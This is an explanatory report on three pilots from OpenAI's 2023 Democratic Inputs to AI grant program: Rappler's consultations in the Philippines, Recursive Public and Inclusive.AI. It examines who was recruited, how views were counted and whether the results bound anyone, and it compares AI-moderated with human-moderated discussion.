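# Public input on AI behavior outside the United States and through decentralized voting: the Rappler, Recursive Public and Inclusive.AI pilots

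## The OpenAI grants and the three pilots

In 2023, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, paid ten teams through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant program to test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems behave. Three of the projects are directly relevant to whether such a process could work beyond one country. Rappler, a news organization in Manila, consulted people in the Philippines. Recursive Public was a collaboration between a British policy institute, a Taiwanese civic community and an AI research organization. Inclusive.AI, led from the University of Illinois, tested voting rules borrowed from blockchain organizations. Its participants were blind people in the United States and people in the Global South, a term for the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and Oceania.

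### What a rule for AI behavior settles

Developers usually decide alone what an AI model may say or show, and how. According to *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI and other companies write internal content policies and then build them into a model's training, with no way to take in the preferences of the groups affected.

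Some choices about AI behavior have no technical answer. In its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI asked whose persona a model should reflect by default: that of a median person in the world, in the user's country, in the user's demographic group, or something else. Suppose a user in Manila asks whether adult children owe their parents money. A model tuned to the world median might answer differently from one tuned to the Philippine median. The model will give some answer even if its developer never considered whose views it should reflect.

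Another of OpenAI's questions was when, if ever, a model should condemn or criticize a public figure about whom groups disagree. Even seemingly safe responses, such as staying neutral or refusing to answer, may favor one side when the figure holds power and the critics do not.

OpenAI wrote that no single individual, company or country should dictate such decisions. Handing them to existing institutions is also difficult. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024), a paper on collective decision-making about AI, lists the obstacles: the technology serves many purposes and changes fast, markets and geopolitics put pressure on developers, and companies can exploit differences between jurisdictions.

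### The grant program

OpenAI's nonprofit arm published the call on May 25, 2023, offering ten grants of $100,000. Applicants could write their own policy question or pick from eight, on topics including medical and legal advice, emotional support, and whether models that read images may identify a person's race or emotions. OpenAI confined the program to model behavior because it could alter a model to follow a recommendation and compare the altered version with the original. It acknowledged that the public might also want a say in AI's economic effects and how its benefits are distributed.

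OpenAI planned to notify the grant winners on July 14 and wanted a public report by October 20, which left teams fourteen weeks to build a prototype, involve at least 500 people and write up the findings. Teams had to release their code under an open-source license. OpenAI also favored processes that could run online at large scale, though it conceded that something is lost without face-to-face discussion. That preference constrained any team trying to reach people with poor internet access.

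OpenAI also told applicants that their specific answers mattered less than advances in the process itself. It was paying for prototypes, and the grants did not require a poll of world opinion on AI.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its January 2024 summary, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams, whose members came from 12 countries. A team's nationality is a poor guide to that of its participants, however. Collective Dialogues, one of the ten, reported results from participants in the United States. Like the three pilots, Ubuntu-AI looked abroad, building a platform to pay African creatives for contributing to machine learning about their own designs.

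In September 2023 the teams presented their work to OpenAI staff and researchers from other laboratories and universities at a demo day. Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the program, had asked each team for "process cards", short technical descriptions of a process's inputs and outputs and how to evaluate it. He modeled them on the documentation that developers write for machine-learning models. The cards were meant to help laboratories see where a process might fit into their own decision-making, and to let teams borrow parts from one another.

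According to the January summary, many teams saw public opinion change frequently, even from day to day, which complicates the other findings. If that holds generally, a single consultation captures public views only at one moment, and a company that wants to follow them has to consult people repeatedly. OpenAI announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to continue the work.

### Three pilots of different kinds

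In its account of the experiment, Rappler blamed social media companies for failing to invest in staff and tools that could pick up local concerns. It said this failure had enabled disinformation, voter manipulation and even genocide, with the worst effects in vulnerable democracies of the Global South. At the pilot's launch in September 2023, Rappler's chief executive, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, presented it as a way to let "Filipino voices be heard" in policy on language models (Rappler, 2023). Participants discussed how AI systems should behave, which Rappler's invitation to the October sessions described more broadly as how AI should be governed (Rappler, 2023). They typed their views in aiDialogue, a chat room where ChatGPT acted as a moderator named Rai, or spoke in groups with a human moderator, online or in person. By October 19, 15 sessions had produced a list of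 95 policy ideas. Rappler kept the groups small and gave each a shared demographic background, partly so that it could trace ideas back to what participants had said.

Three organizations ran Recursive Public: Chatham House, a policy institute in London; the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization based between Britain and the United States; and vTaiwan, a civic community that has spent about a decade bringing online consultation into Taiwanese government decisions. The name refers to recursion, in which the results of one discussion feed the next. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Recursive Public* that AI governance needs this because, unlike passing a law, it never finishes. The team began with an open question about what should be "top of the agenda" as humanity develops and deploys AI, as mySociety (2024) words it in its notice of a later vTaiwan talk.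 It then took a narrower question from OpenAI's list, which asked what principles should guide AI when human rights meet local cultural or legal differences, and whether its answers should change with the place where people use it. Participants wrote short statements and voted on each other's in Polis, an online tool that groups people by voting pattern. About 40 people in Taiwan also met face to face. The project produced maps and summaries of agreement and division, some by language models and some by human analysts, intended for OpenAI, the participants and the public. In their original proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House also hoped to put the findings before leaders at the 2023 global AI summit in Britain.

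Yang Wang and Yun Huang, associate professors at the University of Illinois, led Inclusive.AI with Tanusree Sharma, then a doctoral student, and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford. The university's project page, *Inclusive AI*, lists OpenAI's funding as $110,000, slightly above the standard grant. The team took up another question from the list, which was how varied the people in generated images should be when a user asks for "a CEO" or "a nurse" without giving further details. According to the University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, the team chose this question because the answer would directly affect the groups the team wanted to involve, including people with disabilities and people from the Global South.

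Participants looked at images that OpenAI's DALL·E had made for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". They could discuss the images with an AI agent, and then talked with one another in a forum. Finally, they divided voting tokens, or units of voting power, among four options: keep the current model, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add flags and tags to the request. The platform drew on the mechanisms of decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that manage membership, proposals and votes through rules in software, usually on a blockchain. It randomly assigned people to one of two voting methods and to an equal or unequal distribution of tokens. The pilot produced token allocations and participants' ratings of how fair and democratic the process seemed.

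The three pilots used different methods, so figures such as Rappler's 95 ideas and Inclusive.AI's 177 voters can't be meaningfully compared. Rappler drafted policy ideas through focus groups, which draw out people's views and reasons but don't measure how common they are. Recursive Public mapped opinion among people who had mostly volunteered or come through the team's networks. Inclusive.AI was a randomized experiment on voting rules, run from American universities. Sharma and colleagues write that half the participants lived in the United States, though the group sizes in their results add up to 75 US residents out of 177. Such an experiment can show whether changing the voting rule affects the outcome or voters' opinion of the vote. It is much weaker evidence of what people in Bangladesh or Nigeria want from an image generator.

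### Legitimacy and its four tests

At the demo day, an OpenAI speaker asked the teams to consider "who has the authority and legitimacy" to build a system that reflects democratic will. The speaker's only reply to the question in the transcript, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), was that this was why the company had set the teams the task.

A decision is legitimate when the people it affects have reason to accept it. Legitimacy differs from popularity because a person can have reason to accept a rule she voted against if the process treated her fairly, and may lack reason to accept a rule she likes if a company simply imposed it. Perceived legitimacy, which participants report when researchers ask them, is only part of the matter. Inclusive.AI's participants gave an average rating of 6.14 out of 7 to the statement that their contributions would be used appropriately in the final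 design of the model. They may have been right to feel respected by the researchers, but OpenAI had not promised to use any of their contributions. A survey of participants also leaves out everyone else affected by the result.

OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which "a broadly representative group" exchanges opinions, deliberates, and decides on an outcome in a transparent way. Three tests can be drawn from this definition: who is included, whether they can express themselves, and whether the counting rule is fair. The third is stricter than OpenAI's wording, which requires only transparency, because a transparent rule can still be unfair. A fourth test, which the definition doesn't cover, is whether the result binds anyone.

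Inclusion means matching the participants to the people a decision affects. For a product with users all over the world, even a perfect sample of Americans is not enough. It is harder to say what would be enough. Statisticians would want a sample that mirrors the population. vTaiwan instead seeks what Devine and colleagues call "voices in the room". When Taiwan argued over Uber, the community made sure that Uber drivers, taxi drivers, riders and policymakers all took part, in whatever proportions. OpenAI left the choice open and noted that it could depend on the question, since a local issue may call for local people.

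People can take part in a discussion without having their views recorded accurately. Rappler (2024) reported that when it transcribed spoken discussions with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition tool, some errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said. An attendance list would not show these errors. The form of input also limits what people can express, because someone who can only agree or disagree with a statement cannot explain their reasons with that vote.

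Any process that collects many opinions needs a rule for turning them into one result, even if nobody calls it voting. When Rai condensed a conversation into policy ideas, the software's summary served as that rule. A common difficulty is how to treat a small group with intense views. OpenAI gives the example of Collective Dialogues, where every session included a few people who thought it wrong to restrict an AI assistant's answers at all. Majority voting left them with outcomes they strongly opposed. A rule that gives such people more weight can have the opposite problem. Sharma and colleagues favor quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same option requires more tokens than the last, but they concede that it may overrepresent small groups.

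The remaining test is decision power, a commitment by whoever controls the AI system to act on the result or answer for not doing so. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* defines public participation partly as influence over a system's design and deployment, "including decision-making power".

By that standard the grants fell short from the start, because OpenAI said in its call that the experiments were not, "at least for now", meant to bind its decisions. vTaiwan's consultations normally lead to the Taiwanese parliament, and Devine and colleagues list the lack of any such endpoint among the pilot's main departures from the usual method. Even a perfectly run pilot could produce only advice, which OpenAI could adopt or ignore.

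Meeting one test can make it harder to meet another. Small groups give people room to explain themselves but leave out most of the population, while a large online vote can include many more people but gives them less room to explain. The table shows how each pilot did on the four tests.

| Test | Rappler | Recursive Public | Inclusive.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is included | People from various sectors in the Philippines | International, youth and Taiwanese groups | Global South residents; blind people in the US |
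| How they express themselves | Typed chat or spoken discussion | Short statements and votes; one meeting in Taiwan | AI chat, group forum, voting tokens |
| How views are counted | AI synthesis into policy ideas | Agree, disagree or pass | Quadratic or weighted voting |
| Whether the result binds anyone | No | No | No |

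## Who was recruited and who could take part

All three teams invited people they could reach instead of drawing a random sample. Chatham House used policy networks and friendly newsletters, the Illinois researchers used Facebook and their own contacts, and Rappler invited its readers. Inclusive.AI required participants to have an email address and some experience with tools like ChatGPT, while some of Rappler's sessions required only that people attend and talk.

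### Recursive Public's volunteers

Devine and colleagues recruited 528 people for an open international cohort, 327 for an international youth cohort and 212 in Taiwan. They had no recruitment budget and relied heavily on snowballing, in which people who hear about a project invite others. They also used a website, social media posts, direct emails and newsletters, including those of Effective Altruism London and the Aspen Institute's Rising Leaders program. The youth cohort came from a global network based at Chatham House. In Taiwan the team used existing networks and social media, and approached some stakeholders directly.

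The cohorts add up to 1,067 people, but Devine and colleagues also write that "700+ people" took part in the digital consultations. Some people may have signed up without voting, or belonged to two cohorts, so fewer than 1,067 people probably voted.

The team asked only the international cohort about its background. Its members came from 52 countries, with 52% from the United Kingdom. If that percentage covers all 528 people, about 275 were from the UK and the other 51 countries averaged about five people each. About 65% of the cohort were men, and 52% worked in or around AI. By sector, 21% came from academia and education, 15% from technology and 10% from nonprofits.

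The turnout shows that a small team can interest about a thousand people in a difficult policy subject within a few months, without paying for recruitment. Devine and colleagues take it as a sign that a significant proportion of the general public wants to participate in AI governance, but the turnout can't support that conclusion. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, and subscribers to an effective altruism newsletter were more likely than most to care about AI already.

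### Does "voices in the room" answer the objection?

The team could answer complaints about the British majority with vTaiwan's "voices in the room" principle, which holds that proportions don't matter as long as the stakeholders are there. A good argument for this principle is that a random sample of 500 Taiwanese adults might have included no Uber drivers, and a discussion of Uber without them would have missed facts that only drivers knew. Devine and colleagues go further and say that their model actively encourages input from unrepresentative groups, from small sets of experts to minority communities.

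But the principle requires someone to identify and find the stakeholders, which was manageable for Uber in Taiwan. Recursive Public's question about human rights and local differences used women's rights and LGBTQ rights as examples. A list of stakeholders for that question would start with women and gay people in countries that restrict their rights, and then include religious communities and local lawyers. A call for volunteers in London newsletters is unlikely to reach them.

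The youth cohort voted on whether AI tools used in very religious countries should reflect religious traditions. The team had collected no background information from this cohort, so the results can't show whether any of the voters lived in such a country.

Percentages also depend on who took part. If a team reports that 70% of votes went the same way, a different mix of people could have produced a different percentage. It hardly matters whether more taxi drivers or Uber drivers took part if both groups accept a rule. Polis reduces the problem by identifying statements that win support across groups with different voting patterns, but it can't do much for five people from one country whose views differ from everyone else's.

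In Taiwan, an elected parliament can also make up for some of what a consultation misses, because legislators who receive a proposal from an unrepresentative group still answer to voters who weren't part of it. The pilot had no elected body to do this.

Under this principle, the international cohort didn't have to represent the world's population, but it did have to include the people the question affected. Its figures give little reason to think the team had found them. The Taiwanese track came closer because the team contacted stakeholders directly and also brought participants together in person. Another 36 participants added their opinions online after that meeting, which suggests that meeting face to face can bring people into a digital process as well as follow from it.

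### Inclusive.AI's two rounds

Inclusive.AI sought people whom technology companies tend to overlook. The University of Illinois team's project page lists its target populations as teenagers, people with disabilities, people of color and people from the Global South. The experiment, however, admitted only adults, and visual impairment was the only disability in its entry criteria.

Sharma and colleagues recruited participants through their contacts, their Facebook page and direct messages. Applicants had to use a generative AI tool and either come from the Global South or have a visual impairment. Each participant received a $40 Amazon gift card for about an hour's work, which made it easier for people who couldn't afford to work unpaid to take part. Round 1 had 102 participants from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Nigeria and other Global South countries. Round 2 had 75 blind participants living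 in the United States.

The team has published three different participant totals. The project page and the University of Illinois abstract for a talk about the project both give 235, the University of Illinois report of 2023 gives 183, and the 2026 article gives 177. The report and the article differ only in round 2, where the number of blind participants drops from 81 in the report to 75 in the article. The total of 235 is harder to explain. The researchers had earlier tested discussion topics on 56 people, but adding them to the two later totals gives 239 or 233. The best figure to use is 177, because it matches the sum of the eight experimental groups in the article's statistical tables.

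The demographic percentages are the same in both publications, even though the number of participants changed, and they don't quite fit either total. Both publications put 32.07% of participants in the 18–24 age bracket, which matches 59 people out of 184 but no whole number of people out of 183 or 177. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall demographic breakdown. More responses may be missing from the satisfaction ratings, whose percentages fit about 138 respondents. If that is the right base, more than a fifth of the 177 participants didn't answer those questions.

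The American participants were all blind, and everyone else came from the Global South. Two descriptions of the participants leave this out and make it easy to get the wrong idea of where they lived. Sharma and colleagues at one point call them "177 US internet users", while *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, a Penn State news article about the study, says they came "from around the world".

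The participants were also unusually educated and well-connected. About 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, 77% were under 35 and 60% were men. 52% used an AI assistant almost every day, and another 28% used one once or twice a week. The published figures don't separate the rounds, but only about 50 people in the whole sample lacked a degree. Even if all of them were in round 1, the Global South group, roughly half of that round would still have been graduates, a far higher share than in the adult population of Bangladesh or Pakistan.

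The political questions suited American participants better than the others. About 59% of the sample identified with the Democratic, Republican or Libertarian party, but at most half lived in the United States. Some participants in Asia or Africa must have chosen one of these labels, either to name an American party or perhaps because they read "Democratic" as a general description of their politics. Their answers are weak evidence of where they stand in their own country's politics.

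### Country and disability

Participants in the two rounds differed in both country and disability. A difference between the rounds' results could therefore come from living in the United States, from being blind, or from something else that changed between the rounds. To separate the effects of country and disability, the researchers would have needed a group of sighted Americans or a group of blind people in the Global South, and ideally both.

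The University of Illinois report nevertheless lists themes for the "Global South" beside those for the United States. One supposed difference was in social norms. Participants from the Global South said the nurse and the CEO were standing oddly close together, and one said it would look normal if the CEO were a patient. The researchers found no such concern among the Americans. American manners may be different, but blind participants also couldn't see how close the two figures were.

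The researchers also found the Americans less tolerant of inaccurate images. Participants in the Global South were content with a "middle ground", whereas the Americans wanted either an accurate image or a warning from the system that it was inaccurate. Again, this could be a national difference, but blindness could also explain it. A sighted person can look at a flawed picture and decide it will do, while a blind person may have to rely on someone else's description and so has good reason to want accuracy, or at least a warning, in any country.

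The similarities between the groups are more informative than the differences. Participants in both groups accepted some stereotypes, reasoning that most nurses are in fact women, and wanted more control over the images. Their differences in country and disability were not enough to prevent this agreement. The confounding doesn't affect comparisons of voting rules within each round, because the researchers assigned people to the rules at random. But differences between the rounds can't be attributed to country alone, because the participants also differed in disability.

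### How blind participants judged a picture

Blind people commonly use computers with a screen reader, software that turns on-screen text into speech or braille. Standard screen readers depend on a text description to convey a picture's content. Inclusive.AI's opening question was whether participants would want the picture of the nurse and the CEO presented differently.

The University of Illinois report describes each step from creating an account to voting, but neither it nor the later article by Sharma and colleagues mentions text descriptions of the image or tests with screen readers. Participants knew the prompt and could have learned more about the image from the AI agent, a sighted helper or another description tool. The publications don't establish which of these they used.

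Blind participants were judging a description, whatever its source, and its wording could determine their answer, so two participants given different descriptions would in effect have been answering different questions. For example, "A nurse stands beside a CEO" leaves out both people's gender, which was the subject of the exercise, while "A woman in a nurse's uniform stands beside a man in a suit" reveals the stereotype.

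The Illinois team knew that image descriptions matter to blind people, because it used a dispute about them to explain why blind people should have a say in AI. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, had introduced Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe pictures. According to the University of Illinois report, the service then stopped describing people in images. It hadn't consulted its users, and they protested. A tool with that restriction would have been almost useless for judging a picture of a nurse and a CEO.

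This makes the team's choice of image generation as its topic a little strange. OpenAI's question about identifying race or emotions in images was much closer to the Be My AI dispute, and blind users had direct experience of the issue. Image generation affects them too, and visually impaired participants said that generated images should represent people with disabilities. But they were at a disadvantage in a discussion that started from a picture, unless someone described it well to them.

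The website itself may have kept some people out. A11y Paradise's *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, a summary of research on blind people's use of generative AI, lists unlabeled buttons and missing headings among the barriers participants met. Some tools also gave no signal when an answer was ready. Inclusive.AI added steps to an ordinary chat, including a token ballot and a sign-up process that created a cryptographic wallet. The 75 blind participants show that some people could manage these steps, but anyone who gave up is missing from the results. The study also favored people who had learned to cope with awkward interfaces, because applicants had to be using AI tools already.

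One disabled participant, who relied on AI every day to earn a living, told the researchers that the community discussion had helped refine their preferences. Another doubted that developers would "do the right thing", citing commercial pressures, lack of time and a belief that meeting disabled people's needs was too much work.

### Reaching people offline in the Philippines

Of the three teams, Rappler made the most explicit attempt to reach people who lacked the devices, connections or skills to take part online. It offered in-person and spoken sessions partly to include people it called "technologically left behind". Someone without a computer could attend a meeting, and someone who found typing difficult could talk.

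These alternatives supplemented the chat room. Of Rappler's 15 consultations up to October 19, four combined human and AI moderation, so the other 11 presumably relied on Rai alone. Rappler said it would hold more on-site sessions in the following weeks, but it later reported "over a dozen consultations" for the whole period from September to November (Rappler), which suggests it didn't add many.

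It is much harder to tell who took part. Rappler introduced aiDialogue at the Manila Social Good Summit, an event for leaders in technology, government, business and civil society, according to the Daily Guardian's *Artificial intelligence takes PHL by storm*. It then tried the process on a roadshow in Iloilo, in the central Philippines, and invited its readers to join in. In a later interview, DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, Rappler spoke of developing such tools for work with "our audience". That audience may be large, but it is made up of people who chose to follow Rappler.

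Rappler wrote that participants came from all over the country and from various sectors. Its account gives the number of sessions and policy ideas but does not break down participants by income, age or region. "Various sectors" could mean anything from farmers and bus drivers to lawyers and students. Some of Recursive Public's figures are unflattering, but they let readers see the problem.

Rappler's groups were private, and members of each group shared a background, which can make discussion easier for someone who might keep quiet in front of an expert. But participants hear less from people unlike themselves, and the organizer's choice of groups determines whose experiences are included. If nobody convenes a group of older farmers, the final list of policy ideas may contain nothing from them, however good the moderator is.

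Letting more people take part would have brought its own risks. Rappler warned that organized mobs and disinformation networks had manipulated opinion in online civic spaces, so even a survey might reflect manipulated opinion. Private groups are harder for such networks to flood. Sharma and colleagues also worried about bots and people with several accounts, and suggested checking identity documents or biometric data in future. Those checks could keep out fake voters, but also people who have no documents or don't want to share biometric data to vote on how an image generator behaves.

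### The optimism of online participants

In its January 2024 summary, OpenAI reported that most of the ten teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide. Most of the recruitment platforms they looked at were unavailable or had too little reach. Some teams also found that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism correlated with greater support for the behavior of AI models in general. OpenAI didn't name the teams or give the size of the difference, so no team's results can be corrected for this bias.

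A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 60% of a country's people are online and 70% of them approve of a proposed rule, while only 40% of those offline approve. Nationwide approval is then 58%. Even a perfectly random sample of internet users would put approval near 70%, and adding another 10,000 of them would only make that wrong estimate more precise. Pollsters can give extra weight to groups with too few respondents, but not to a group with none. To estimate the views of people offline, they would have to assume that, say, a rural woman who uses ChatGPT thinks like her neighbor who has never been online.

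The large share of Recursive Public participants who worked in or around AI could have introduced a related bias. The international cohort voted 42 to 4 for the statement "We need less discussion on how to moralise AI", roughly as one might expect from people who build the technology. But the cohort also voted 75 to 6 for legislation and regulation to make the use of AI transparent, so its members weren't simply defending the industry. Without a breakdown of votes by occupation, it's impossible to tell how much their jobs influenced their votes.

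Inclusive.AI offers more direct evidence that attitudes to AI can affect how people judge a consultation. Sharma and colleagues found that participants with more trust in AI, particularly in its fairness, also tended to consider the voting method and the way the platform distributed voting power more relevant to the decision. The correlations were about 0.33 and 0.31 respectively, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These are modest relationships, and some of the effect could come from people who tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Still, they are a reason to expect people who already like AI to rate a process more highly. A fair test would have needed many participants who distrust AI or refuse to use it, but Inclusive.AI excluded anyone who didn't already use a generative AI tool.

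## AI-moderated and human-moderated discussion in the Philippines

Rappler ran some sessions with Rai and others with a human moderator, which allows a small comparison of the two. Rappler reported that participants recognized that AI moderation had more potential to scale, but that more of them found the human-moderated sessions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy.

### From a conversation to a policy idea

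Rappler wanted to combine the countable answers of a survey with the depth of a focus group. It planned to use a language model to analyze what people wrote or said in their own words and produce both explanations and figures. For instance, if twelve people each typed a paragraph about AI-generated videos of politicians, the model's summary might show that nine wanted labels on such videos and list their reasons. The count would be right only if the model had interpreted all twelve paragraphs correctly, and it would describe only those twelve people.

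Rappler created Rai by prompting ChatGPT, which means it told an existing model in ordinary language how to behave. At the launch, Rappler (2023) invited people to register on a website and start chatting. Rai gathered their answers, summarized the discussion, asked follow-up questions and drafted rules and policy ideas. Rappler (2023) told people invited to two evening sessions that October to expect an hour and a half in the chat room. According to the Daily Guardian, participants remained anonymous, which Rappler hoped would protect their privacy, reduce name-calling and keep the discussion on its subject.

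Follow-up questions matter a lot because they can turn a vague opinion into something close to a rule. Suppose a participant types that AI should respect artists. She might want companies to pay for the pictures they train on, or want image generators to refuse to imitate a living painter. A good moderator asks which she means, and perhaps whether the rule should also apply to a student making a school poster. Without her answers, the policy that a model drafts from her comment may not match what she meant.

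For the human-moderated sessions, Rappler transcribed the discussions with Whisper and used language models to draw policy ideas from the transcripts.

The two kinds of session therefore used AI at different points. If a model summarizes a spoken discussion badly, someone can use the recording to correct it, but an answer is missing from the record entirely if Rai failed to ask an obvious follow-up question.

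Rai's use of ChatGPT was also awkward because participants were discussing rules for systems like ChatGPT, and Rappler planned to submit the results to OpenAI. A participant in the chat room who wanted strict limits on OpenAI had to explain them to an OpenAI product, which then generated the wording of the proposal. Rappler didn't report that ChatGPT softened any criticism, but it didn't report checking for this either. It could check by giving the same chat logs to a human analyst or another company's model and comparing the proposals.

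OpenAI found that some participants in the wider grant program were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy and wanted to know when and how a democratic process relied on it.

### Why the groups were small

Small groups made it easier to trace each idea to participants' comments. Rappler thought this tracing could build confidence in the system and make the process more credible.

A language model can easily write a sensible policy that nobody in the group proposed. Its training data contains so much writing about AI policy that it is likely to suggest "require independent audits" whether or not anyone mentioned audits. In a group of eight, an editor could read the entire conversation, look for the comment behind the idea and see whether anyone objected to it. With thousands of submissions, the editor would probably need another language model to do the search, and would have to trust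 that model too. These checks also work with anonymous comments, because the editor doesn't need to know who wrote them.

Omitted comments are harder to find than invented ideas. Tracing a summary's ideas back to comments can expose inventions, but to find omissions, someone has to start with the comments and look for each one in the list of ideas. Rappler described only the first check. The second is at least as important in a consultation meant to bring in neglected concerns, because a summary is likely to drop an unusual worry that one person mentions once.

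A consultation can use small groups and still reach many people. If Rappler wanted to hear from 1,000 people in 90-minute sessions of eight, it would need 125 sessions, or about 188 hours of moderation. That would take one human moderator more than a month of full-time work, while a chatbot could run all the sessions in one evening.

AI moderation makes it easier to hold many conversations, but much of the difficulty then moves to combining the results. Rappler's first 15 consultations produced an average of just over six ideas each, and at that rate 125 sessions would produce about 790. Someone would have to decide which similar proposals were really the same and merge them. A merged idea might draw on dozens of comments from different groups, some of them in conflict, and would be much harder to trace.

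Rappler called the policy ideas from its small groups "initial." Starting with groups whose members share a background makes sense, but they may not notice how their proposals would affect people outside the group. A natural next step would be to show each group the other groups' ideas and ask for objections. Rappler's published articles don't mention such an exchange, or a vote on the combined list.

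### The 95 ideas

The 95 policy ideas came from the 15 consultations that Rappler had held by October 19, 2023. The sessions continued into November, but in January 2024 Rappler still reported "at least 95" ideas, so it's unclear how many, if any, the later sessions added.

Rappler took the 95 ideas as evidence that language models could process spoken and written contributions and capture the views of diverse stakeholders. The pilot supports the first claim, because the software turned both kinds of discussion into lists of proposals. The number of ideas doesn't show whether the lists captured people's views, because a language model will produce policy ideas on request even after a thin discussion, and two groups that want the same thing may add two ideas to the total. Rappler could have tested this better by showing participants the proposals from their own session and asking whether they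 recognized their views, or by having a human analyst draw up a separate list from the same discussion.

In its articles about the results, Rappler doesn't quote any of the 95 ideas, though their content matters more than their number. It does report that transparency was one of participants' key concerns, and it cites a Stanford study in which most generative AI systems did badly on transparency. The articles don't say how many ideas were duplicates, how many dealt with conditions in the Philippines, or how many would have been new to OpenAI.

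Those omissions make it hard to tell from the total of 95 ideas what holding the consultation in the Philippines added. Transparency is a common demand that a focus group in Ohio could also have raised. If most of the ideas were like this, Filipinos would still have a claim to be heard on rules that affect them, but OpenAI would have learned little that it couldn't have learned at home. A few proposals based on local experience would make a stronger practical case for consulting people there.

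Rappler's 49-page *Preliminary Report* accompanied an October article on the pilot. Rappler said it would update the report once it had finished collecting contributions. OpenAI (2023) links to that article as the project's report in its list of the ten teams' work and doesn't list a separate final report.

### Did participants really prefer a human moderator?

The preference for human moderators is plausible, but Rappler's evidence for it is weak. Rappler described the feedback as initial and gave no figures, so "more participants" favoring the human sessions could mean 11 people out of 20 or 19 out of 20. Rappler also didn't report in its articles how many people answered or whether each of them had tried both kinds of session.

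Only four consultations had combined the two kinds of moderation by October 19, so any feedback from people who could compare them directly came from those four sessions. If Rappler instead compared the ratings of different groups, any difference may have arisen because the people in the human-moderated groups were more talkative or more interested in the subject.

The sessions also differed in more than the moderator. People typed to Rai but spoke to the human, and in some cases sat in the same room. Rappler designed the sessions this way to give participants a choice and to see whether they expressed themselves differently in writing and in speech. This was a sensible way to include people, but it makes the comparison hard to interpret. Ninety minutes of typing is tiring whoever asks the questions, and some participants who seemed to be comparing a person with a machine may have been comparing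 conversation with typing.

Rappler could have separated these effects by having every participant type in a chat room and randomly assigning each group to a human moderator or Rai. Random assignment would spread talkative people and chatbot skeptics across both conditions, apart from chance differences, so a large gap in the ratings would probably come from the moderator. Two more conditions, one with a human moderator and one with an AI moderator, both speaking aloud, could show whether the gap changed when nobody had to type.

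People who volunteer to spend an evening talking to an AI moderator are probably more curious about AI than most, and OpenAI reported that some teams' online recruits leaned optimistic about it. This self-selection should have favored Rai, so if the volunteers still preferred the human moderator, a less enthusiastic public might well do the same. However, people who came to Rappler's in-person events may have had the opposite bias, since they had already chosen to meet other people face to face.

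Rappler's reputation may also have affected the results. Rappler found participants among its readers and at its events, so many of them probably already had some trust in it, which would have helped a moderator working on its behalf. They might have felt differently about a moderator from a government ministry or from OpenAI, and might even have preferred to type anonymously to a machine.

Human-moderated sessions also made participants feel heard, according to Rappler. But these sessions were transcribed with Whisper, which could change a speaker's meaning, while people who typed to Rai wrote their own record. Some participants may therefore have left a spoken discussion feeling well understood, even though the model received a transcript containing something they hadn't said. Rappler could have tested this by asking participants to correct the transcript before anyone drafted a policy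 from it. A feedback form at the end of the session would miss the problem, because participants wouldn't yet have seen the transcript.

Later work on AI moderators is consistent with Rappler's feedback. Ipsos' *Mind or machines* (2025) discusses moderators built from several AI agents that share the work. Ipsos, a market-research company with a commercial interest in this field, found them better than a single chatbot but still worse than human moderators. It suggested that developers study what good human moderators do, including how well they know the subject.

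The University of Florida's *Human-AI Collaboration Can Be an Effective Tool in Qualitative Research* (2025) describes a study with a similar result, in which human-moderated virtual focus groups gave more emotionally rich and contextually detailed responses than AI-assisted methods alone. Because the groups met virtually, being in the same room can't explain their advantage. The study concerns what participants said, whereas Rappler asked how they felt about the session, so the findings complement each other. Neither shows how much of a human moderator's advantage comes from better questions and how much from people's willingness to open up to another person.

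A policy consultation needs candid answers as well as rich ones. Someone may tell an anonymous chat room about a bad experience with an employer but keep quiet about it in front of a moderator and seven strangers. A consultation could also use Rai to collect views from many groups and human moderators to follow up on the proposals that caused the most disagreement. Rappler's argument that no single type of consultation would be enough fits combining the two methods better than choosing between them.

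### Why the ideas were hard to enforce

Rappler found that language models were limited in their ability to write "enforceable constitutional policy ideas". "Constitutional" probably refers to what AI developers call a constitution, a written set of principles for a model to follow. An enforceable rule has to specify who must do what and how to check whether they did it. A law also needs a consequence for breaking it.

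A proposal that AI systems should be transparent, for example, meets none of these conditions. It could require a company to publish a list of its training data, make its chatbot give sources, or tell people when they are talking to a machine. A company could do only one of these things and claim to comply.

Part of the difficulty may have come from the questions Rappler asked. According to its main account, Rappler used aiDialogue to ask how AI systems should behave, but in the October invitation it asked how AI should be governed. The first question leads to instructions for a model, such as "tell the user when you are unsure". A developer can train a model to follow that instruction and measure how often it does. The second leads to duties for companies and governments, such as paying artists or opening a complaints office, which model training cannot fulfill.

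Rappler intended to send the results to OpenAI, but at the launch it also said Rai's ideas could help policymakers write legislation for AI platforms around the world. A legislator and an engineer need very different drafts, so a vague proposal from Rai was reasonable unless Rai had been told which of them would receive it.

Better drafting could also weaken the link to what participants said. Suppose a group agrees that people should be able to complain when an AI system harms them. An expert might turn this into a rule that a company must reply within 30 days and that a regulator can fine it if it doesn't. The deadline and the fine make the rule enforceable and far more useful, but nobody in the group proposed either.

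Experts could still contribute by marking and explaining their additions, then sending the draft back to the group. Participants who had never considered a deadline could then say whether 30 days seemed too long. The extra round would take time and require the same people to return, but it would keep the final decision with the group instead of its editors.

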